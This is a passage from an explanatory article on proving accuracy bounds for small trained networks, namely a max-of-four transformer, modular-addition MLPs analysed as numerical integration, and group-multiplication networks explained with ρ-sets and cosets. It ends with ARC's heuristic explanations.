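When the wrong answer is 49, token 50 would favour the right answer by 21.7 if it received all the attention, so its g is −21.7. Token 49 would likewise favour the wrong answer by 21.7. Tokens 48 and 12 favour neither answer on average. Each copy of token 49 therefore adds 0.29 × 21.7 = 6.3 to the top line.

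| Sequence | Top line | Lead of 49 over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 12, 50, 48) | −21.7 | −20.0 |
| (49, 12, 50, 48) | −21.7 + 6.3 = −15.4 | −11.2 |
| (49, 49, 50, 48) | −21.7 + 12.6 = −9.1 | −5.5 |

The top line of the mixed sequence is halfway between those of the other two, as expected. The logit for 50 is well above the other logits in all three.

The proof needs fewer checks because it covers many mixed sequences at once. Suppose the largest token is 50, the last is 48, and exactly two of the first three tokens are smaller than 50. The 50 can be in any of three places, and each smaller token can have any of 50 values, so there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. The proof covers them all by checking only 50 pure cases, one for each possible value of the smaller token. Over the whole input space, it checks 178,816 pure cases instead of 16,777,216 sequences.

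### The complete calculation

The certificate computation runs as follows:

1. Multiply out the five tables.
2. Go through every combination of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens among the first three positions. For each combination, test every possible value of the smaller token as a pure case.
3. For each pure case, assume the most harmful order of the tokens.
4. Count the values that pass. If n values pass and there are two smaller tokens, as in the example, then 3n² sequences are certainly right. Similar formulas cover the other combinations.
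5. Add up these counts and divide by 64⁴.

The order of the tokens matters slightly because of the position corrections. Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order for attention puts all copies of the smaller token either in the positions that attract the most attention or in those that attract the least. The program tries both and keeps the worse result. This saves little work with four tokens, because a pure case then has at most three orders, but a pure case with 20 tokens can have 92,378. Positions also add a little to the logits directly, and for this the program assumes that all the attention falls on the most harmful position.

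Many pure cases need the same table entries and intermediate results, so the program computes each of these once and stores it. Testing each of the 63 wrong answers in every case would exceed the cubic budget. Instead, the program finds the largest g for each token over all the wrong answers and combines these values, even if they come from different wrong answers. It treats the direct path in the same way.

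The tools in the previous section search for a worst case while they run. Gross and colleagues did most of that search by hand, proving in advance which few sequences could be the worst. The program then only has to do the arithmetic for a particular network.

The whole calculation takes about 2^25 (34 million) FLOPs and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31% across the 151 copies. The true average is 99.92%, so the tightness is about 0.95. The same number of FLOPs would run the model on four individual sequences, going by the published FLOP count per run, or about 500, going by the lower estimate. Even if all 500 answers were correct, they would only prove an accuracy of at least 0.003%.

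### Where the missing accuracy goes

The proof leaves about 4.7% of sequences unconfirmed, although the network gets nearly all of them right. The worked example shows how this can happen. With 49 as the only wrong answer, the top line for (49, 49, 50, 48) was comfortably negative. But the program combines the worst wrong answer for each token. For token 50, that might be some number whose logit is only 7 below the right one and not 21.7. Gross and colleagues report that the gap is at least 7 about 96% of the time in the copy they studied most closely. The two 49s still add 12.6 in favour of answering 49, and token 48 now adds 1.8 in favour of answering 48. The total is

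−7 + 12.6 + 1.8 = 7.4.

This is positive, so the pure case fails, even though no single wrong answer would score higher than the correct answer, 50. The program then leaves unproven the 297 of the group's 7,500 sequences that have a 49 among their first three tokens, including (49, 12, 50, 48).

Sequences that contain both the largest token and the number just below it make up 6.1% of the input space, so they could explain the entire shortfall. When the gap is larger, the other tokens receive so little attention that these pessimistic assumptions rarely matter.

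The calculation shows whether the model's answer is right, and also gives a limit on how far ahead any wrong answer could be. Gross and colleagues point out that this limit makes the proof fairly easy to adapt to log-loss, which also depends on how confident a prediction is. They expect upper bounds on accuracy to be straightforward to prove too, mostly by swapping minimums and maximums.

### Longer inputs

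Gross and colleagues applied the same proof to 604 more networks, 151 for each of four larger versions of the task. They could not run the exhaustive check on these, so they estimated the true accuracy by sampling.

| Tokens in sequence | Vocabulary | Exhaustive check (FLOPs) | Cubic proof (FLOPs) | Accuracy proved | True or estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 99.92% |
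| 5 | 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 99.90% |
| 10 | 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 99.88% |
| 10 | 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 88.2% | 99.72% |
| 20 | 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The paper's estimates for exhaustive checking of longer inputs rise somewhat faster than the formula above. For ten tokens, the paper gives 2^86, or 7.7 × 10^25, which is about three times the figure from scaling up from four tokens.

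The computation needed for the cubic proof grows as v³k², where v is the vocabulary size and k is the sequence length, so it no longer grows exponentially with sequence length. With a vocabulary of 64, the proof took less than two minutes even for sequences of 20 tokens. The bound weakens as sequences get longer, but it is still far from vacuous at 20 tokens, where there are 64^20 (about 10^36) possible sequences.

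### Exact numbers and rounded ones

The gap between exact and rounded arithmetic described in the first section affects these percentages. Gross and colleagues explain that a complete proof would need two error limits. The first, ε, would cover the difference between the computed bound and the same bound in exact arithmetic. The second, ε′, would cover the difference between the accuracy of the exact network and that of the rounded one. If the computed bound is b, the network as it runs would be guaranteed an accuracy of at least b − ε − ε′.

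They did not calculate either limit. Rounding can change a prediction only if two logits are almost equal, so the correction is probably very small in this network. But without it, the proof is incomplete for the network that a computer runs.

### How much the proof depends on what the network learned

Most of the cubic proof follows from the architecture, since the three paths, the averaging argument and the theorem about order hold for any weights. Gross and colleagues say the averaging results also apply to other tasks where a network must pick out one element of its input.

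The architecture also accounts for a large part of the saving. By a rough count, running the exhaustive check with the five tables instead of the original matrices would take about a thousand operations per sequence, or about 2^34 in total, and would still give the exact accuracy. Pure sequences and the program's other shortcuts reduce this total by another factor of about 500, but they lower the guaranteed accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. That factor grows rapidly with longer inputs, because the tables reduce the computation per sequence but not the number of sequences.

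The program reads the values of the learned weights from the tables, as any verification tool would. The weights also guided the design of the proof. Gross and colleagues could assume the worst order without loosening the bound much because they had found that position hardly matters. They could likewise treat the smaller tokens pessimistically because they knew that the largest token usually receives nearly all the attention.

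The cubic proof uses little of the explanation. It never uses the fact that one component dominates the QK table, or that attention grows 3.4-fold with each unit. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proof uses at most the fact that the network attends to the largest token and that "everything else is noise". A simple description of the QK table doesn't help a program that has already computed every entry. The dominant component would become useful only if the compute limit were too low to multiply out the whole table.

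## A network that adds modulo 59: replacing neurons by an integral

The cubic proof could multiply neighbouring matrices together because its network has no neurons between them, and consecutive linear steps combine into one. For example, doubling a number and then tripling the result multiplies it by 6. With a ReLU in between, positive numbers are still multiplied by 6 but negative ones become 0, and no single multiplier does both. Ten linear layers of 512 by 512 weights can be multiplied into one matrix with 262,144 entries, but with ReLUs between them they can't be combined this way, so all 2.6 million weights remain.

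Language models contain many such layers, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Gross told Filan that non-linearities seem to be the hardest part of a network to compress, so they need the most attention from anyone trying to understand the network.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the first case study in rigorously compressing such a layer. Their networks add two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, keeping the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network is a one-layer transformer with its attention fixed at ½ for every token, so the attention step only averages the two numbers' representations. This step is followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons and then 59 logits. They trained 151 of these networks on 80% of the possible pairs and closely studied one, which gets every pair right.

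The network has only 59² = 3,481 input pairs, so checking them all is easy. The aim was to find out whether an explanation of the neurons could replace that check.

### What was already known

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), had worked out most of the algorithm. The network places the numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock face, with number n at the angle kn. For "frequency 12", k is 12/59 of a full turn, or 2π × 12/59. Averaging the points for a and b gives a midpoint inside the circle, and the direction of that midpoint depends only on a + b. The neurons then somehow double its angle, and the logit for answer c comes out roughly proportional to

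|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 12, an answer that is wrong by 5 scores 99.4% as much as the right one, because 12 × 5 = 60 is just over one full turn of 59. At frequency 18, the same wrong answer scores −99% as much as the right one. The main model adds the scores from frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

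The unexplained step was the doubling. According to Yip and colleagues, earlier work had confirmed it by running the MLP layer on every input. For one related network, Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons and showed that their combined output closely follows 8·cos(2t + 2), where t is half the angle of the sum. This shows what the neurons compute together, but the list of weights is as long as what it describes and doesn't explain why the sum should be a cosine.

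### The pattern in the neurons

Yip and colleagues rewrote each neuron's weights as waves. A wave has a frequency and a phase, which is how far it is shifted along the circle. They found three regularities in the main model:

- Each neuron has one main frequency. For most neurons it explains over 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and over 98% of the variance in its output weights, and the two frequencies almost always match.
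- The phase of the output weights is twice the phase of the input weights, with an R² above 0.99 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit).
- The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread roughly uniformly around the circle.

A neuron with phase φ therefore receives the average of cos(ka + φ) and cos(kb + φ). By a standard identity, this equals

cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ).

The first factor is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so its size can be taken outside the ReLU. The neuron then adds its value to the logit for c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). Apart from the shared factor, the logit is a weighted sum, over all the phases φ, of

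ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ).

With many phases spread around the circle, this sum approximates an integral over φ, in the way that narrow rectangles (here, one per neuron) approximate the area under a curve.

### The value of the integral

Let u = k(a+b)/2 + φ be the shifted angle. Then 2φ = 2u − k(a+b), and the integral becomes

∫ ReLU(cos u) · cos(2u − k(a+b−c)) du.

The function repeats after a full turn, so the shift does not affect the limits, and u can still run from −π to π. Expanding the second cosine gives a cos 2u part and a sin 2u part. The sin 2u part contributes nothing, because its values at u and −u cancel. What remains is

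cos(k(a+b−c)) · ∫ ReLU(cos u) · cos 2u du.

ReLU(cos u) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2. Inside it, cos u · cos 2u = ½(cos u + cos 3u), which integrates to ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔. So the whole integral is

(2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)).

If the shared factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU lets through the other half of the wave. The value stays the same, because shifting every phase φ by half a turn changes 2φ by a full turn and restores the original expression.

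The choice of non-linearity affects only the number 2/3, which would be 4/3 with the absolute value in place of ReLU and π/2 with squaring. A purely linear layer would give 0, so it would not work. In the interview, Gross traced the compression to moving the inputs and outputs outside the integral, after which one only has to show that the remaining number is positive.

In an earlier workshop version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) present the result as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches that test for features. The result is a clear counterexample, though it comes from a task with a circular structure.

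### Six neurons by hand

Suppose only six neurons share a frequency, with equal weights and phases 60° apart. Each rectangle is 2π/6 ≈ 1.047 wide. If a + b = 0, the logit for c = 0 is calculated as follows.

| Phase φ | Neuron's value, ReLU(cos φ) | Output weight, cos 2φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 120°, −120°, 180° | 0 | – | 0 |

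The products add up to 0.5, and 0.5 × 1.047 = 0.524. The exact integral is 0.667. For an answer on the opposite side of the circle, the same neurons give −0.524 instead of −0.667, and for one a quarter of a turn away they give 0, which is exact. Six neurons are therefore enough to rank these three answers correctly. The largest error for any input is 0.24, which occurs when the angle k(a+b) is 60° and c is the right answer.

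Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In hindsight, this approximation is the same rectangle rule for the absolute value, with only two phases, 0° and 90°.

### Bounding the error from the phases and weights

Finding that worst error meant considering every input. Yip and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. They lay the rectangles end to end in order of phase. Each neuron's weights determine the width of its rectangle, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase gives the height. At a distance x from that phase, the curve is therefore at most 2x above or below the top of the rectangle.

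If the phase lies inside the rectangle, at distances α and β from its two ends, the area between the curve and the top of the rectangle is therefore at most

α² + β².

The widths and phases come from different weights, so a phase can also fall outside its own rectangle. In that case the limit is β² − α², where β is the distance to the farther end. The paper swaps the expressions for the two cases in print, so its figures depend on the program having them the right way round. The limits don't contain a, b or c, so their sum bounds the error for all inputs.

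In the six-neuron example, α and β are both 0.524, so each rectangle contributes at most 0.55 and the bound is 3.3. This is too large to be useful, at about fourteen times the worst error and five times the integral. For N evenly spaced neurons, the bound is 2π²/N, or about 19.7/N, which drops below 2/3 at 30 neurons.

Two adjustments bring the calculation closer to the trained network. Output phases are only approximately twice the input phases, so the program adds each neuron's discrepancy multiplied by its width. Yip and colleagues also split the ReLU into two halves,

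ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The linear half, x/2, integrates to zero, so a percentage error for it would be meaningless. The main bounds apply to the absolute-value half, which contributes the entire 2/3. Its curve repeats every half turn, so the program can interleave neurons from opposite sides of the circle and use narrower rectangles.

Once the phases and widths are known, the calculation takes time of order (neurons + 59), or a few hundred steps. Passing all 3,481 pairs through one of the layer's two matrices takes 3,481 × 512 × 128 multiplications, about 228 million, because the network represents each position by a list of 128 numbers. Reading the matrix once takes 65,536 steps. In the interview, Gross said that the number of steps in a proof would ideally be the number of parameters plus the number of inputs, whereas brute force needs their product, and that the integral reading roughly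 achieves this ideal for the MLP layer. Yip and colleagues leave for future work a description of the layer, including its phases, that can be checked in fewer than 59 × 512 steps (about 30,000).

### How good the bounds are

For the main model, the errors as a share of the average size of the integral are:

| Frequency | True error, by brute force | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
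| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

All four bounds are below 100%, so they are better than assuming that the absolute-value half contributes nothing, but they are between 10 and 17 times the true error. Gross called them "kind of bad" in the interview.

The other networks follow the pattern less consistently. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's input and output frequencies match, excluding neurons whose largest component is a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons fail to match. Of the 100, 78 show the doubling of phases with an R² above 0.9 at every main frequency, and 54 pass a test for roughly uniform phases.

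Yip and colleagues then calculated bounds for the 358 combinations of network and frequency in these 100 networks. The true errors were small in 295 combinations (82%). For those 295, the median bound on the integration error was 47% of the integral, and 99% of the bounds were non-vacuous. They conclude that the method gives a useful bound whenever the phenomenon occurs. That seems fair, but the conclusion doesn't cover the third of the networks excluded at the start or the 18% of combinations excluded after a brute-force check.

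### Why the sum is more accurate than the proof can show

Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and much of the error cancels. The bound ignores this and treats all the errors as having the same sign. Yip and colleagues say they do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

The uneven spacing of the phases makes the problem worse. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. If these were evenly spaced with equal weights, the bound would be about 20% of the integral, even without interleaving. But the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049, nearly as large as their average, which is roughly what we would expect if the phases were scattered at random.

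Random scatter doesn't explain the network's accuracy either. A sum over 116 independent random phases with equal weights would typically miss the integral by about 30%, whereas the trained network's error is 5%. Something about the way training arranges the phases and weights makes the errors cancel, and Gross told Filan that the researchers do not understand what it is. He had noticed that whenever he got stuck compressing a proof, there was some part of the network he had not understood.

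Later work has studied the phases without settling the question. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found them neatly spread only about half the time and gives no firm explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes two-layer networks in which each neuron has a separate phase for each input, and the output phase is the sum of the two. The doubling in Yip and colleagues' networks fits this rule because each neuron has the same phase for both inputs.

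Two other papers prove that random phases work if the layer is wide enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that when a ReLU network's weights are exact cosines with independent random phases, the probability that it answers correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for idealised networks built from cosine or square waves. The rectangle calculation bounds the error of a particular trained network with 512 neurons. These theorems do not, but they explain why the design works in principle.

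### The secondary frequencies

The integral predicts logits that contain the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|. When a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, this factor is close to zero, so all the answers score about the same. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. The two sums differ, so the midpoint does not determine the sum.

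The main model's actual logits fit the plain formula cos(k(a+b−c)) better (R² of 0.98) than the formula with that factor (0.86). When Yip and colleagues looked at only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the formula with the factor fit better (0.99) than the plain one (0.85). So the integral describes that half very well, and the linear half must contribute something that the first account left out.

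The missing piece is a second, weaker wave in each neuron, nearly always at twice the main frequency. Neurons with main frequency 12 also respond to 24, and those with 22 respond to 44, which is equivalent to 15 because a cosine is the same for 44 and 44 − 59 = −15. The second wave's phase is about 2φ plus half a turn, and the half turn reverses its sign. The linear half of the ReLU passes this wave on unchanged apart from halving it, and integrating over the phases as before gives a contribution proportional to

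−cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's logit where the main term is close to 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the second term has 0.3 times the strength of the first. The total multiplying cos(k(a+b−c)) is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if a = b, 0.71 if they are a quarter of a turn apart, and 0.3 instead of 0 if they are exactly opposite. The second term therefore makes the logits depend less on a − b.

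Zhong and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the number representations and called it an "accompanying pizza". They gave essentially this formula and recognised that it compensates for opposite pairs, but judged it unimportant for the final predictions because their network was still right 99.7% of the time without it. Losing about ten of the 3,481 pairs barely changes average accuracy, but it would be serious for a proof that the network never fails. The pattern is common in Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, where about 84% of the neurons have their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency.

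### What the guarantee leaves out

The bounds cover one part of the calculation, the absolute-value half of the ReLU applied to each neuron's main frequency. Several other parts of the network also affect the logits:

- The linear half of the ReLU cancels exactly in the integral but not in a sum over finitely many neurons. Yip and colleagues propose storing its effect in a 59-by-59 table instead of bounding it.
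- The secondary frequencies change each neuron's input, and so do its weaker waves and the constant added before the ReLU.
- A direct path carries the token's own representation both into the neurons and around them to the logits. The part that goes around the neurons mostly accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the logits.

Most of these are probably small, but a guarantee has to account for them. The paper therefore doesn't prove a lower bound on accuracy like those proved for the largest-of-four network. To get one, Yip and colleagues suggest writing every matrix as an ideal version plus a remainder and bounding how much the remainders can change the logits.

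Using the method on another MLP layer would require ordering its neurons so that neighbours behave almost alike and each neuron's weight matches its share of the range. The integral would also need a formula, although Yip and colleagues think some of the steps could work without one. They call the approach highly labour intensive and say it needs automated tools before it has any practical use.

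## Networks that multiply group elements: using symmetry and choosing between explanations

Addition modulo 59 is a simple example of a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. (In a chain of combinations, it also doesn't matter which neighbours we combine first.)

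The six ways of reordering three objects form a group. Applied to ABC, they give ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The product xy means "do y, then x". If y swaps the last two places and x swaps the first two, xy turns ABC into ACB and then CAB. Doing x first gives BCA instead, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied small networks that receive two elements of a group and predict their product. Gross, who also worked on this paper, told Filan that a symmetry in the modular addition networks had inspired it. The main experiments use S₅, the group of 120 reorderings of five objects, which has 14,400 input pairs. Each network has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. A neuron has a left value for each possible first input x, a right value for each second input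 y, and an output weight for each answer z:

logit for z = bias(z) + sum over neurons of output(z) · ReLU(left(x) + right(y)).

### One run that settles every pair

Nine neurons are enough to multiply reorderings of three objects, with one neuron for each combination of a starting place j and a final place i. Number the places 1, 2 and 3. Let y(j) be the place to which y moves the object in place j, and let x⁻¹(i) be the place from which x moves an object to place i. The neuron computes

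ReLU(x⁻¹(i) − y(j)),

and the network subtracts this value from the logit of every answer that moves an object from j to i. Apart from a constant added to all the logits, this is Wu and colleagues' general formula applied to three objects.

If the two places match, then xy moves the object from j to i and the neuron subtracts nothing, so the right answer never loses anything. A wrong answer involves three neurons, one for each object, and their differences add up to zero because each place number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The differences can't all be zero for a wrong answer, so at least one is positive and the answer always loses something.

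For example, suppose x swaps the first two places and y swaps the last two. Answers that put A first lose 1, answers that put A third lose 2, and answers that put C third lose 1. The neurons for B all return 0.

| Answer (result on ABC) | Logit if x and y are both the identity | Logit if y swaps the last two places and x the first two |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | −2 |
| ACB | −1 | −1 |
| BAC | −1 | −1 |
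| BCA | −2 | −2 |
| CAB | −2 | 0 |
| CBA | −2 | −2 |

Both columns contain the same six numbers in a different order, because the logit for z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is z with x cancelled from the left and y from the right. When z is the right answer, xy, this expression equals the identity. Wu and colleagues call a network with this property bi-equivariant. Changing the inputs only changes which answer gets which logit, so one run on one pair shows that the right answer's logit is the highest by 1 on all 36 pairs. For S₅, the same check takes one run instead of 14,400.

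The task itself has this symmetry, because multiplying the first input by g on the left and the second by h on the right changes the correct answer from xy to g(xy)h. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) point out in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* that nothing in ordinary training enforces the symmetry, so a trained network may not have it. They still used it to predict, from the multiplication table alone, two equally good candidates for the 16-dimensional part of the 120-dimensional embedding space where S₅ networks end up. Restricting networks to one of these from the start reduced the median number of training steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy from 64,050 to 150. An analyst may therefore know some of a network's structure before training it, although a proof still requires checking the weights.

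### Cosets and ρ-sets

Researchers had already given two accounts of these networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used representations. A representation, written ρ, assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. Chughtai et al. proposed that the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In the S₅ network they studied most closely, two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

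Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the simple representation that multiplies by +1 or −1. Their explanation starts with subgroups, which are sets of the group's elements that are themselves groups. For example, the reorderings ABC and ACB form a subgroup because both leave A in first place, and so does any combination of them. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. In this example, each coset contains the reorderings that send A to the same place or those that put the same object first, depending on the side of the multiplication.

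The coset explanation makes three claims about a neuron:

- Its left value is the same for every x in a coset.
- Its right value is the same for every y in a coset of a related subgroup.
- The two values cancel exactly when the product xy lies in one particular coset.

If the neuron fires, the product is outside that coset, which might mean a certain object is not in a certain place. With 25 such facts, the network can identify any reordering of five objects. Stander and colleagues found strong evidence that neurons work this way by comparing each one with all 156 subgroups of S₅, or all 1,455 of S₆. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total.

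Wu and colleagues' explanation uses ρ-sets, which are finite sets of vectors that the matrices of an irreducible representation permute. For three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set, because the six reorderings of the objects correspond to the triangle's rotations and reflections. The corners of a regular tetrahedron form a ρ-set for four objects, and five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions form one for five.

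According to this explanation, a neuron's weights come from two points of a ρ-set, b and b′, and a direction a:

- left(x) = b · ρ(x)a
- right(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′
- output(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

It also claims that a circuit includes every pair of points, each with the same total weight, and that all the circuit's neurons share one a. In the nine-neuron network, b and b′ are corners of the triangle, and a is a direction along which the corners are equally spaced.

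The nine neurons fit the coset explanation too. A neuron's left value depends only on which object x moves to place i, and its right value only on where y moves the object in place j. The two cancel when xy moves an object from j to i. But the argument that a wrong answer always loses something relied on all the neurons using the same three numbers, and the coset explanation doesn't include that condition.

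The two earlier accounts are compatible as descriptions of single neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's left or right values have the ρ-set form exactly when they are constant on cosets and are also a weighted sum of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation. ρ-sets also explain why S₅ networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the first representation and 10 for the second, so a circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

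Later papers support parts of this picture. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves, for an idealised form of training, that each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation.

### The proof in four steps

The certificate computation receives the network's weights and an explanation, which labels each neuron with its representation and its points. The program checks that the points really form a ρ-set and that a is the same throughout a circuit, so a false explanation can't raise the bound above the true accuracy. It then works as follows:

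1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Find its margin, meaning the lead of the right answer over the best wrong answer. Because of the symmetry, one run is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how much of this lead the real network could lose through its differences from the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible loss. On these pairs, the real network must be right.

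The idealised network for three objects has a margin of 1. Suppose a real network's logits always stay within 0.4 of the ideal ones. The right answer's logit can drop by at most 0.4 and a wrong one's can rise by at most 0.4, so the right answer still leads by at least 0.2. If the limit were 0.6, the proof would fail, although the real network might still get every pair right.

Only the second step benefits from the symmetry, since the real network is not exactly symmetric. In the third step, the program calculates the neurons' values for every pair in both networks. It saves work by calculating only the right answer's logit and bounding the errors on all the other answers together. It computes this bound by multiplying the size of the differences in the output weights by the size of the neurons' values, then adding similar terms for the remaining differences. The bound assumes that errors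 in separate neurons reinforce each other as much as possible.

Gross told Filan that the first half of such a proof explains how the ideal weights produce the right answer, and the second explains how this particular network comes close to those weights. He described the second half as fiddly but reusable, because much the same error calculations had worked for the largest-of-four and modular addition networks.

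### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, all with essentially perfect accuracy, and compared three programs for proving lower bounds on that accuracy. The exhaustive check took 2.20 seconds on average. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and proved an average lower bound of 50.4%. The coset program could not prove a bound above 0% for any network.

The ρ-set average combines very different results. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for roughly half the bound was 0%. A small majority of the bounds were non-vacuous.

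The exhaustive check takes about 128 × 120³ (221 million) steps, while the ρ-set program takes some multiple of 128 × 120² (1.8 million). The gap widens with larger groups, but at this size the multiple and other overheads evidently cancel most of the program's advantage. The time also excludes finding the explanation, which an automated procedure does several times for each network. The researchers keep the version with the best bound.

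Inspection showed that many of the networks with poor bounds really did depart from the explanation. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others the circuit lacked some pairs of points. These two faults affected 45 of the 100 networks. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the whole 50.4% average across all 100, so the faulty networks must have had bounds near zero.

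The faults are more common in networks for A₅, the group of 60 even reorderings of five objects (those that take an even number of swaps). They appeared in 78% of those networks and in 48% of the networks for S₄, the group of all reorderings of four objects. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the log-loss, but got no meaningful bound even for S₅.

### Why the coset bound is zero

For one S₅ network, the ρ-set program proved that accuracy is at least 100%, while the coset program proved only the trivial bound of 0%. The network's neurons fit both descriptions, but a proof based on the coset description has to assume more.

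This happens in the nine-neuron network even though there are no errors to bound. The coset program computes how strongly the neurons for a given coset are guaranteed to fire when the product lies outside it. Each coset has only one neuron here, and for some of these products its difference is negative, so ReLU returns 0. The guaranteed firing is therefore 0, and so is the guaranteed margin. The program can't use the fact that another neuron fires whenever this one doesn't, because that follows from the numbers the two neurons share.

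Adding a mirror-image neuron for each coset, with the signs of its left and right values reversed, would solve the problem in this small example. In the trained networks, the coset program found margins above zero, but the possible difference between the real and idealised logits was much larger than these margins. The coset explanation specifies little about the output weights, so the program assumes a simple pattern that the real weights don't follow closely. The explanation also leaves out the bias, which is large in practice. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without a bias, but those networks spread the missing term over their output weights, and the bound was still zero.

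### Whether a vacuous bound refutes an explanation

The coset explanation is right about single neurons even in networks where its bound is 0%, because any neuron that fits the ρ-set description must also have left and right values that are constant on cosets. A bound of 0% therefore does not show that the explanation is false. The explanation lacks enough detail about how the neurons work together to determine what the whole network does.

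Experiments that intervene on a network can miss this gap. Stander and colleagues tested their coset explanation by changing parts of the S₅ networks. Reversing the sign of the left values alone reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both sides left it at 100%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so the coset explanation can't apply. Accuracy was again 0% with one sign reversed, it was 99.7% with both reversed, and the absolute value again lowered the loss. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, though failing them could have counted against it.

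A proof is a stricter test because it also has to rule out everything else the network might be doing. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, where one would have to describe growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison. An explanation may describe the main mechanism correctly and still fail this test because nobody has found a way to rule out the rest without much computation.

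Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. They wrote both programs themselves and acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in the coset program may have been stronger than necessary, so someone else might get a better bound from the same explanation.

The ρ-set program's failures are more informative than the coset program's, because it gave nearly perfect bounds for dozens of other networks with the same pessimistic error calculation. When its bound failed, it was therefore reasonable to suspect the explanation, and inspection then found specific faults in many of these networks. The coset program gave no useful bound for any network, so we can't tell from its results whether the explanation is incomplete or the proof is weak.

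## A Boolean circuit: estimating instead of proving

The coset program failed to prove a useful bound because it had no computationally efficient way to rule out harmful combinations of errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, expects this problem to make proofs fail for any large network. ARC explains why in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post released alongside the 2024 paper by Gross and colleagues, whose work ARC supported.

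A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, even if most of those interactions have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to another curve detector in a later layer. The weights between the two suggest what the later neuron responds to, but a proof would also have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal. Researchers who explain networks normally assume there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

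It is generally hard to prove that something has no structure. The decimal digits of π show no pattern, and about a tenth of those computed so far are zeros, but nobody has proved that this continues, or even that zeros never stop appearing. Still, 1/10 is the best estimate for the share of zeros, because we know of no reason for 0 to be more or less common than the other digits. ARC wants to reason about neural networks in the same way, and calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation.

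### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such estimates. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

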